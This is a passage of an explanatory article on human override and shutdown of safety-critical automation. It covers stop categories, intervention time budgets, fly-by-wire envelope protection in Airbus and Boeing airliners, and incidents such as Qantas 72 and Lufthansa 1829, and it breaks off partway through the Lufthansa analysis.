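# Human override and shutdown of safety-critical automation: fly-by-wire aircraft, nuclear plants, vehicles and the kill-switch question

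## Override, disconnection and shutdown: what each one does

Safety-critical automation is computer-controlled machinery whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include airliners, nuclear reactors and many road vehicles, and engineers have given each of them some way for a person to step in, such as a lever, pedal, switch or red button. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long asked whether these controls always work. The question is newer for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and accounts that let them act. People tend to ask it as a yes-or-no question about whether a human can always overrule or stop the machine.

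"Overrule" and "stop" cover several different acts, which require different things of the person and leave the machine in different conditions. An airline pilot can take over from the autopilot but cannot stop the aircraft in mid-air. A factory worker can stop a press with one hand but may be unable to correct its movements while it runs.

### Three ways to step in

An override is human input that prevails over the automation while the automation keeps running. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver notices that the car is about to roll onto the soil around an unprotected tree, so she makes it change direction sooner than it otherwise would, while the parking system continues to steer.

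Disconnection removes an automatic function from the control path while the machine keeps operating. For example, many lorries have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to, so some drivers switch it off. Herrmann notes that they sometimes forget to switch it back on, which leaves the risk of a collision higher.

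Shutdown stops the machine or process itself, as the stop button on an escalator does. It is the most complete of the three acts, but Herrmann observes that people would often rather let a doubtful process keep running, or find an unofficial way around it, than face a slow and awkward restart.

Herrmann proposes a button that would suspend the brake assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant would come back on and signal that it had done so. This would help drivers who forget to switch the assistant back on, but it would also return part of the decision to the machine. Herrmann also allows for systems that cut a person's intervention short if it might lead into danger, so a designer who adopts the idea still has to decide whether the person or the machine has the final say. Herrmann bases the proposal on analysis and examples, and knows of no empirical studies that have determined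 what such a control would need.

Override, disconnection and shutdown all depend on both the authority and the ability to intervene. The design of the machine and the rules for its use determine whose command prevails. Ability depends on whether the person notices the trouble, understands it, can reach the control and can manage the machine afterwards. A new employee beside a stop button has the ability but not the authority if only supervisors may halt the line. The reverse case is more dangerous because the rules make it look as if the person can intervene. Designers have made some military aircraft unstable to make them more manoeuvrable, and NASA's *F-8 DFBW in flight* names the F-117A and the X-29 among aircraft that no human could fly if their computers failed. A regulation could authorise an X-29 pilot to switch off the computers, but doing so would destroy the aircraft.

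Standards for stop buttons deal mostly with whether a person is able to stop the machine. The 2006 edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, since replaced, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off (ISO, 2006). The person does not have to work through a menu or remember a sequence, but this helps only if they have already seen the danger.

### From the sidestick to the control surface

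Older airliners such as the Airbus A300 and A310 have rods, cables and pulleys running from the cockpit to hydraulic servo-controls, which move the main control surfaces: the elevators that pitch the nose up or down, the ailerons that roll the aircraft, and the rudder. This linkage carries the pilot's commands, while hydraulics supply the force, which human muscle cannot. Tomayko (2000), in *Computers Take Flight*, a history of NASA's research on computerised flight control, remarks that even a powerlifter would have trouble moving a large airliner's surfaces directly against a 500-knot airstream. The autopilot drives the same linkage, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has a mechanical connection to the servo-controls.

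In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's input goes as an electrical signal to computers, which move the control surfaces. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes the process from the manufacturer's side. The pilot tilts a sidestick, a short joystick beside the seat. The flight computers read a forward or backward tilt as a demand for a certain load factor, which is the aircraft's lift as a multiple of its weight, and a sideways tilt as a demand for roll. They compare the demand with the aircraft's actual behaviour, measured by motion and airspeed sensors, and calculate surface positions using a set of rules called the control law, which may also limit what the pilot can command. The computers then send an electrical order to the actuator, which moves the surface under hydraulic power. The sensors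 measure the aircraft's response, and the calculation starts again.

Switching off the autopilot removes one source of commands but leaves the flight computers in place. If the pilot switched those off too, the sidestick could no longer move the control surfaces, because it is wired only to the computers and the cables a pilot might once have fallen back on are gone.

Airbus kept some mechanical control on the A320, through links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, the movable tailplane. According to the aviation magazine Airways, this back-up is meant to hold the aircraft's attitude while the crew reset the systems after a total power failure, not to provide complete control of a flight. The back-up depended on an earlier choice about the shape of the aircraft. A less stable airliner needs less downward force on its tail and so has less drag. Briere and colleagues explain that the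 designers reduced stability only to the point beyond which they expected no significant gain, which left an aircraft that a pilot could hold on the mechanical link without artificial stabilisation. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, records that the rudder also moved to full electrical control on the A340-600, which entered service in 2002.

Concorde already had analog electrical controls, with a mechanical back-up on all three axes, when the NASA pilot Gary Krier took off in a modified F-8 fighter on 25 May 1972. Wires and a computer from the Apollo programme had replaced the F-8's entire mechanical control system. A second electronic system served as a back-up, but according to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire Aircraft* (2002), the pilots never needed it in flight during the first phase of testing. The F-16 fighter followed in the late 1970s. NASA's fact sheet describes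 the F-16's system as digital, but Tomayko and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission call it analog. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire to every control surface of an airliner with the A320, which entered service in early 1988, and Boeing adopted fly-by-wire for the 777, which entered service in 1995.

When pilots can fully control an aircraft's surfaces only through computers, the aircraft needs several computers. Identical copies are not enough because they are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a single fault or condition disables several supposedly independent channels at once. The later F-8 carried three identical computers running identical software, and Tomayko reports that engineers worried a single software error could disable all three almost simultaneously. For the A320, Airbus bought two types of computer with different processors, designed by different teams, and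 ran four software packages although one could have performed the same functions.

On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both elevator and aileron computers stopped working. Traverse and colleagues cite the case as a reason for having a second type of computer. The same reasoning applies to any off-switch. If its signal runs through the computer it is supposed to stop, one fault can disable both.

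### Safe states and stop categories

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm. A conveyor belt is in a safe state when it is stopped. A driverless car that cannot continue its trip has to reach a stable, stopped state known as a minimal risk condition, and stopping in a fast lane is unlikely to qualify. A reactor trip, the rapid insertion of control rods, ends the nuclear chain reaction, but the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft has no safe state in flight, so its control system has to keep working until it lands.

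On the Airbus A310, the digital system controlled only the slats, flaps and spoilers, which are auxiliary surfaces on the wing. A runaway of one of these could be catastrophic, but if the system stopped working, the crew would have more work but could manage, so "off" was an acceptable condition. On the later A320, the computers control all the surfaces, and Traverse and colleagues say the system must never send out a false order and must also remain available under all circumstances.

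Airbus designs its flight control system so that individual computers can shut down while the system keeps running. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, relays cut the computer's outputs and a standby computer takes over almost at once. A single working computer is enough to fly the aircraft safely. The threshold must be wide enough that small differences between sensors don't cut off healthy computers, but narrow enough to catch errors larger than the aircraft can tolerate.

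Most industrial machines are simpler cases, and the standard for their electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping them. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the European version:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators at once, and whatever is moving comes to rest uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
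- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 can still be used for ordinary stops, and the practical guide *Stop Categories* recommends it where a machine contains devices that need power to stay safe. The drawback is that the machine is still live if anyone then reaches into it.

But cutting the power can also create a hazard. A vertical axis, such as a lifting arm, may drop when its motor loses power, so the guide recommends fitting a mechanical brake or other hardware to hold the load. Engineers have to build the safe state into the machine beforehand, because the button only puts the machine into that state.

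European law requires an emergency stop on almost every machine. Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, reads the EU's Machinery Directive as requiring at least one on every machine, while Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* mentions two narrow exemptions. The latter guide describes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", a back-up for emergencies that employers may not rely on as their primary means of reducing risk. One good reason for this limit is that a person needs time to use the button.

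### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of a fault and unavoidable harm. An intervention succeeds only if everything it involves fits inside:

*detection + decision + action + machine response < time to harm*

Detection is the time until somebody notices, decision is the time to choose what to do, and action is the time to reach and work the control. Machine response is the time the machine then takes to carry out the command.

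In an invented example, a worker's sleeve catches on a conveyor belt 1.2 metres from a pair of rollers. The belt moves at 0.4 metres per second, so the sleeve will reach the rollers in 3 seconds. A colleague takes 1.0 second to notice, 0.5 seconds to decide and 0.8 seconds to hit the stop button, a total of 2.3 seconds. If the motor then brakes the belt to a halt in 0.5 seconds (a category 1 stop), the belt stops after 2.8 seconds, before the sleeve reaches the rollers. If the button only cuts the power (a category 0 stop) and the belt coasts for 2.0 seconds, it stops after 4.3 seconds, which is too late, even though the button worked as designed. The belt covers less ground as it slows, but allowing for this doesn't change either outcome. On this machine a category 1 stop is therefore safer, although category 0 sounds more drastic.

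If the factory doubles the speed of the belt, the time to harm falls to 1.5 seconds. The colleague takes 2.3 seconds to act, so the harm occurs before the machine begins to respond, and a better brake can't prevent it. The colleague has the same authority over the belt as before but can no longer use it in time. A sensor at the rollers' guard that trips the brake within 0.1 seconds could prevent the harm even if the faster belt needs a full second to stop, because the total of 1.1 seconds is less than 1.5.

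The time a person has to intervene varies greatly from one machine to another. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives an automatic warning that a pump is about to fail and deliberately lets it run, with a spare at hand, to see whether the prediction was right. She has time to do this, but an operator watching many automated processes can't follow all of them in detail, and may notice a problem too late even when there was plenty of time to act. Pilots of unstable fighters have far less time. Tomayko writes that a pilot can level an old biplane by hand after a gust at 70 knots, but has no time to react at 1,000 knots. The fighter's computers have to make those corrections, and the pilot's commands reach the aircraft through the computers.

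## How fly-by-wire limits what a pilot can command

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so engineers can program them to carry out only part of a command. Functions that do this are called envelope protection. They keep the aircraft within set limits of speed, bank, load and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle of attack, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

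A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit while the limiting function is active, no matter how hard they pull, but can exceed a soft limit by applying extra force. Airbus chose hard limits for its airliners and Boeing chose soft ones, and each company has a fair case for its choice.

### Airbus normal law

Normal law applies when the flight control system is working properly. Under this law, tilting the sidestick forward or back commands a load factor, or a pitch rate at low speed, according to a manual extract that A33Zab (2011) posted in *AF 447 Thread No. 5* on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. In both cases the pilot commands a result and the computers position the control surfaces to achieve it, which makes that result easy to limit.

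The cap on load factor is 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight. Aviation Today reports that engineers design the structure for this load plus a 50 per cent safety factor, so the aircraft should withstand up to about 3.8 g. The negative limit is usually quoted as −1 g with the flaps up.

The computers stop a roll at a maximum bank angle, usually quoted as 67 degrees. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2.56 g at 67 degrees. This is close to the load limit, so a pilot could not hold height in a steeper turn without exceeding it anyway.

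Airbus also lists pitch-angle limits, which prevent climbs and descents that are too steep, and overspeed protection, which raises the nose if the aircraft goes too far beyond its maximum speed.

Angle of attack has the most elaborate protection. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) explains it in *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). The computers use two thresholds, Alpha PROT and Alpha MAX. When the angle of attack passes Alpha PROT, the stick's position sets an angle of attack instead of a load factor. The aircraft stays close to Alpha PROT with the stick centred, and can reach but not exceed Alpha MAX with the stick all the way back. To return to the ordinary mode, the pilot has to push the stick forward, and how far or how long depends on the angle of attack at the time. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB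 (2010), states that an A320 in normal law cannot be stalled.

Normal law also changes near the ground. Code7700, citing an Airbus training manual, describes a flare mode that begins at 100 feet on the approach. The stick then moves the elevators directly, and the computers add a nose-down tendency so the pilot has to keep pulling back gently, as in an older aircraft.

### Alternate and direct law

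The protections depend on working computers and sensors. Airbus says they survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures disable some or all of the protections. The aircraft then drops from normal law to alternate law, or further to direct law.

*Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes two versions of alternate law, with the type of failure determining which one applies. In both, pitch control works much as it does in normal law and the load factor limit remains, but the hard protection against stalling is lost. In the second version, the stick also moves the roll surfaces directly. Air France 447 went into alternate law over the Atlantic in 2009. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, disconnected the autopilot and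 autothrottle, and reverted to a law with fewer protections. Newer software adds alerts and protections in alternate law, which Airbus says it has been bringing to its whole fly-by-wire family since 2020.

In direct law the stick position sets the surface position, and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand. More has to fail before direct law takes effect. A post in *AF447 Thread No. 3*, also on PPRuNe, lists the triggers on the A330 as the loss of all three air data or inertial units, of all three primary computers, or of normal control of both elevators. A forum post is weak evidence for an exact list, but the pattern agrees with the NTSB's description, in which the law depends on the state of the computers, the equipment connected to them and the hydraulics.

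Pilots have no switch for choosing a control law. They can force the aircraft out of normal law by switching off enough of the units that normal law relies on, such as air data units, and may need to if false readings have triggered a protection. This is an awkward way to disconnect the protection because the pilot has to know which units to switch off and find the time to do it.

### The Boeing 777 and 787

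The Boeing 777's flight controls use two layers of electronics, which FlightGlobal describes as three digital primary flight computers and four mainly analogue actuator control electronics units. The actuator units read the pilot's controls and send the signals to the flight computers, which calculate how the control surfaces should move and send commands back for the actuator units to carry out.

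Normal mode includes protection against stalling, overspeed and excessive bank. In secondary mode the primary flight computers still supply the commands, but FlightGlobal notes that the protections may be inactive, for instance if the aircraft has lost its air data. In direct mode the analogue units stop taking commands from the primary flight computers and decode the pilot's control inputs themselves.

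The pilot feels the protections as force on the control column. The column gets heavier as airspeed rises, and near a limit the pilot gets warnings and still more resistance. According to Aviation Today, a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed 2.5 g and even reach 5 g. Similarly, according to Flightradar24's *Inside Boeing and Airbus*, a pilot who keeps forcing the column as it gets heavier will stall the aircraft. Flightradar24 also reports that 787 pilots still have to trim for speed, so they feel a change of speed as a change in the weight of the column.

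A 777 pilot can also use a single guarded switch to disconnect the primary flight computers and put the aircraft into direct mode. This removes the protections, but the pilot's commands still travel through the analogue electronics, so the aircraft remains fly-by-wire. Boeing kept the three modes and the switch on the 787.

In normal operation, computers reshape the pilot's commands in both the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A320, and Airbus itself counts the 777 and 787 among aircraft with envelope protection. It is therefore too simple to say, as people often do, that the computer has the final decision in an Airbus and the pilot has it in a Boeing. An Airbus pilot decides where the aircraft goes and meets the hard limits only at the edges of the flight envelope. Most crews rarely come near those limits, since an airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. When enough equipment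 fails, an Airbus automatically gives the final decision back to the pilot.

The designs differ in what happens at the limit and in whether a pilot can choose to remove the protections from a working aircraft. Other manufacturers also let pilots override the automation. Aviation Today mentions the MD-90, whose pilots can push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust. It also cites the Embraer 145, on which one button disables the autopilot, the elevator trim and the stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down before a stall.

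### What a harder pull is worth

Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted something similar for Airbus. Aviation Today reports that he proposed a sidestick button that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with another. He argued that if a pilot suddenly saw a hillside ahead, overloading the aircraft might damage it, but less than hitting the hill would.

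The geometry shows how much the extra load would gain. When an aircraft pulls up from level flight at speed V and load factor n, its path bends upward in an arc of radius

*R = V² / (g(n − 1))*

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. One unit of load factor is already holding the aircraft up, so only the remaining n − 1 bends the path. At 130 metres per second, about 250 knots, the radius is about 1,150 metres at 2.5 g and 690 metres at 3.5 g.

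Suppose a ridge lies 300 metres ahead. An aircraft pulling 2.5 g rises 40 metres before reaching it, and one pulling 3.5 g rises 69 metres, a difference of 29 metres (about 95 feet). Aviation Today puts the margin between survival and death in most such accidents at 100 feet, so these figures support Rogers's argument.

John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered that hard limits let a pilot react faster. An Airbus pilot who sees the hill can pull the stick straight to the stop without worrying about stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The system finds the best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. A pilot without hard limits has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull late or too gently. In the example above, a delay of just over half a second cancels the advantage of the 3.5 g pull. Experiments would be needed to show whether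 airline pilots would hesitate that long, and Lauber himself said there were no data to base training for an override button on.

There is a further difficulty for Rogers, which is that the extra load is available only at high speed. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of speed. If V_s is the speed at which the aircraft stalls in level flight, the greatest load factor the wing can produce is therefore

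*n_max = (V / V_s)²*

ignoring the effects of high Mach numbers, which reduce it. A pilot needs 1.58 times the stall speed to reach 2.5 g and 1.87 times to reach 3.5 g. In the ridge example, then, the harder pull is possible only if the aircraft's stall speed is below about 135 knots. On an approach flown at 1.3 times the stall speed, the wing can produce at most 1.7 g, and a pilot who pulls for more will stall before coming near either limit. A button that raised the load limit would do nothing there. One that also released the limit on angle of attack could do harm, and Lauber warned that it might take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one.

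### China Airlines 006

Aviation Today cites the case of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP in support of the override. On 19 February 1985 the aircraft, which had conventional controls, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot kept the aircraft level as its speed fell, and countered the uneven thrust with only the ailerons and spoilers until it reached the limit of its authority. The captain applied no rudder. The aircraft was already rolling to the right when he disconnected the autopilot, and it then rolled over and dived into cloud.

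He did not stabilise the aircraft until about 9,500 feet. The flight recorder showed 4.8 g on the way down and then 5.1 g, twice the usual design load. Large parts of the tailplane came off, and the wings were permanently bent upward by two to three inches, which was still within the manufacturer's tolerances. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries. The aircraft's low weight near the end of a Pacific crossing helped, because the force on a wing depends on weight as well as load factor.

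A 2.5 g limit would therefore have stopped the crew from using some of the aircraft's strength, but it is much less clear that they needed it. In cloud the captain did not know which way up he was, and his pulling slowed the aircraft so much that the recorder shows speeds between 54 and 110 knots, far below its stall speed of about 155. He had to lower the nose and try again. He regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. By his account it was then passing 180 knots, and the recorder shows 221 knots when the descent had ended. At those speeds the wing could have produced at most about 1.3 g and 2.0 g, so a 2.5 g limit would not have affected the final, successful recovery. However, the earlier pulls did slow the descent, and gentler ones might have left the captain too little height to recover.

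Lauber responded that an Airbus would never have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to maintain speed. That is plausible, but it is an argument for a better autopilot, since a designer could add such a protection and still let the pilot pull 5 g. The NTSB found that the captain was preoccupied with the engine, failed to monitor his instruments and relied too much on the autopilot.

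### US Airways 1549

In January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after striking geese near New York, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The flight-envelope protections kept working throughout because the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. The NTSB found that the aircraft would otherwise have dropped out of normal law, the control mode that provides the full set of protections.

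The captain flew more slowly than the safe speed he meant to keep, and in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed the crew could normally select. Ground-proximity alerts, which were sounding repeatedly, take priority over the aircraft's spoken low-speed warning. Angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. In the last 50 feet the captain pulled the stick fully back to raise the nose and soften the impact.

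In the Hudson ditching, the nose came up less than the captain commanded. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the 17.5-degree maximum for its weight and flap setting. An NTSB performance study, which the PPRuNe thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* quotes, attributes the weakened response to a separate feedback term in the control law. That term is active in the protection mode and damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again.

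*Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB agrees that the system weakened the captain's inputs, but adds that the protection let him pull the stick fully back with no risk of stalling, and that the aircraft gave the best performance available at that moment. It blames the hard touchdown partly on the low speed. It doubts that many pilots could have done better, because pilots who tried the manoeuvre in a simulator met all of Airbus's touchdown targets in only one of twelve attempts, even though they knew the engine failure was coming.

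The captain had less authority than the published limit implied because of a feature that Airbus's training did not cover. The NTSB recommended adding it to the training. Three years later, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that the aircraft was slowing down. BEA found that the pilot flying held the stick back for more than ten seconds without realising that the protection was limiting him. He came out of the protection unintentionally, when he pushed the stick forward for another reason. The striped band on the speed scale showed the protection throughout, but there was no audible alert.

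### Airbus's accident figures

Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. If the protections had caused most of that reduction, the few metres of height they can take from a pull-up would seem a minor drawback.

The figure can't show this, because aircraft with the protections also tend to have more reliable engines, clearer displays, better warning systems and crews trained in better simulators, among other differences from older aircraft. Airbus also does not say which years or which older aircraft it used for the comparison. The figure doesn't show whether hard limits prevent more accidents than soft ones either, because Airbus names the 777 and 787 as examples of protected aircraft. A fairer test would compare Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft of the same age on similar routes, though loss-of-control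 accidents are now so rare that the result might be mostly due to chance.

### The rules on disconnection

Regulators have been firmer about the autopilot than about the limits in the control law. The US rule, 14 CFR 25.1329 (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*), requires each pilot to have a quick disconnect for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, which on an Airbus is the sidestick, and another for the automatic thrust on the thrust levers. Both must be within easy reach while the pilot is using those controls. Disconnection must normally cause no more than a slight change in the flight path, and both pilots must get a warning they can see and hear when the autopilot goes off.

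The rule also forbids the autopilot from creating a hazard when a pilot grabs the controls and applies force against it. *SE032*, an industry safety plan for autopilot design, goes further and calls for autopilots that yield to significant force. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot disconnect failed.

One paragraph of the rule is directly relevant to China Airlines 006. It requires the aircraft to have a means of staying within an acceptable margin of its normal speed range when the autopilot or automatic thrust is in use, and of preventing the system from steering it to an unsafe speed. A 747 autopilot that held altitude while the aircraft lost speed would probably not meet that requirement today.

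Europe's counterpart is CS 25.1329. In 1997 the FAA asked an advisory committee to harmonise the American rule with the European rule at the time, JAR 25.1329, and the committee's work led to the current American rule.

These rules cover the autopilot and automatic thrust, but not a switch for envelope protection. The FAA has handled hard limits separately, through special conditions for individual aircraft types. An A320 and a 777 can therefore both satisfy the disconnection rule, although only the 777's pilots have a switch for the flight computers.

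## When flight computers act on false sensor readings

Airbus's hard limit on angle of attack works only if the flight computers receive accurate measurements of that angle. If the measured value is much higher than the true one, the computers can lower the nose of an aircraft that is not close to stalling. Pulling the stick back may not stop them, and disconnecting the autopilot does not turn off the protection.

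### How the computers compare three sensors

An angle-of-attack sensor is a small heated vane that turns with the air flowing past it. The A320 family has three, and each feeds its own air data reference unit (ADR), which converts the local angle at the vane into an angle for the whole aircraft. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by the German accident investigators, describes how the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) compare the three values. They reject any ADR whose value differs from the mean of the three by more than a threshold. They use the values from ADR 1 and ADR 2 for their calculations and the third as a check, unless they have rejected ADR 1 or ADR 2.

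Suppose two sensors read *a* and the third reads *b*. The mean is (2*a* + *b*)/3, so the third reading is ⅔|*a* − *b*| from the mean, twice as far as the other two, and reaches the rejection threshold first. The computers therefore reject the faulty sensor if one fails, but reject the only working sensor if two fail at the same value. Comparing the sensors still guards against a single fault, which the original MCAS, an automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX, could not do because it used one sensor at a time.

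The larger A330 has a further safeguard against brief errors. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), its flight computers normally use the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either one differs significantly from the other two, the computers instead use a value from memory for 1.2 seconds.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply air data and motion data, began to send intermittent false values, or spikes. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The unit marked the false air data as valid, and the crew got no fault message about that data.

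The computers' memory could handle a single spike, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. According to FlightGlobal, the computers treated a spike that arrived after the 1.2 seconds had expired as valid data. They then lowered the nose to correct a high angle of attack that the aircraft did not have.

The spikes began at 12:40:26 local time, and the autopilot disconnected within seconds. At 12:42:27 the computers commanded the first pitch-down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. A second pitch-down at 12:45:08 reached 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost about 400 feet. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 of these people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had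 been seated with their seat belts unfastened.

The autopilot was already off when the nose dropped, so the disconnect button on the sidestick could not help the crew. They could still pull the stick back, but that input reached the elevators only through the computers that were acting on the false angle. The false command lasted two seconds, so a pilot who took one second to notice the pitch-down and another to respond would have acted only as it ended. The crew regained control because the fault passed, and they could then use the stick to climb back to 37,000 feet. They had no assurance that the fault would not return. They diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

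Switching off the faulty unit would have stopped the spikes, since the ATSB found that it kept behaving abnormally until someone shut it down. To do this in time, the crew would have had to identify the cause within two minutes among mostly false warnings. Airbus later issued a procedure for this failure and redesigned how the computers process angle-of-attack data.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB judged this rate acceptable under the certification rules for a "hazardous" failure, the category below "catastrophic". Because the estimate rests on one event, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. It is more worrying that Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations of the system in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal the flaw.

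### The A320 recall of 2025

The Australian investigators never found out what set off the spikes. One possible cause was a single event effect, in which a high-energy particle strikes an electronic component. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report on the same accident, explains that radiation from the Sun and the wider galaxy produces showers of particles in the upper atmosphere, one of which can change a 1 to a 0 in a chip. The chip may suffer no lasting damage, and switching the power off and on clears the error. ATSB had too little evidence to say whether this had happened on Qantas 72.

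A similar suspicion arose after an incident on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down without a command from the crew. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the American investigators' text, lists a height loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators at the BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other.

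On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In an alert to operators, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running software version L104. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed short positioning flights without passengers beforehand.

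Kammel and Philip's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the change. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but the agency expected only about 550 to need work, at three hours each. By the Monday after the announcement, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the change, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

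The solar explanation has not held up well. Clive Dyer, a space weather specialist at the University of Surrey, points out in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that solar radiation was unremarkable on the day of the flight. He suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026, calls a malfunction of the ELAC only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention the Sun. American investigators have cited a concern with the software's design in similarly cautious terms, and their published account describes the investigation as ongoing. The software may have been vulnerable whatever the source of the particle, so the recall could have been the right decision even if Airbus was wrong about the Sun.

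University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) called the event "uncannily similar" to Qantas 72. The two flights look alike from the cabin, but the suspected faults are in different places. The Qantas computers received false values from outside, and a better comparison of the three sensors could have caught them. If the data in the later event went wrong inside the ELAC, accurate readings from all three sensors would not have prevented the error.

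The JetBlue pilots did not have to override the automation, because the disturbance ended and the autopilot, which had stayed on throughout, restored the flight path. EASA warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits, so in a worse case the structure might have failed before the pilots could intervene. The regulators therefore dealt with the fault by having the software removed.

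### Lufthansa 1829

On Lufthansa 1829 the fault did not pass. The aircraft was an A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. BFU gives this timeline in local time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:48 | The aircraft takes off in rain. |
| 07:56–07:57 | The readings from vanes 1 and 2 stop changing, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. |
| 08:03 | The captain sees the band that marks the protection on the speed scale rising unusually fast. |
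| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilot. The protection takes effect and lowers the nose. |
| About 45 seconds later | The captain takes over and pulls the stick fully back. |
| 08:04:54 | The ELACs reject ADR 3, the only unit with a working vane. |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is stable at 27,000 feet with the stick two-thirds back. |
| 08:36 | The crew switch off ADR 3. Nothing changes, and they switch it on again. |
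| 08:52 | Maintenance staff report that vanes 1 and 2 may have frozen. |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off ADR 2. The aircraft enters alternate law and they can release the stick. |
| 09:49 | The aircraft lands safely. |

Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet and that two agreeing sensors outvoted the correct one. The timeline suggests a worse problem, because the computers rejected the correct sensor a full minute after the protection had taken effect. Until then they had accepted all three sensors as valid but used only the first two in their calculations, so the correct reading had no influence on the elevators.

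The vanes had frozen at an angle that was normal for the climb, and the reading became dangerous only as the aircraft accelerated. Alpha PROT, the angle at which the protection takes effect, falls as the Mach number rises. By 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the measured angle of 4.5 degrees that the computers were using. Lowering the nose, as the protection commands, would normally bring the measured angle back to Alpha PROT, but a frozen vane's reading does not change. The aircraft also gains speed in a dive, which lowers Alpha PROT further and prolongs the nose-down command.

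The stick still had some effect, since it could command any angle from Alpha PROT (released) to Alpha MAX (fully back). The computers stop lowering the nose when the angle the pilot commands equals the measured one. If the commanded angle rises evenly with the pull, the fraction of full travel needed to hold the aircraft steady is

*pull = (α_frozen − α_PROT) / (α_MAX − α_PROT)*

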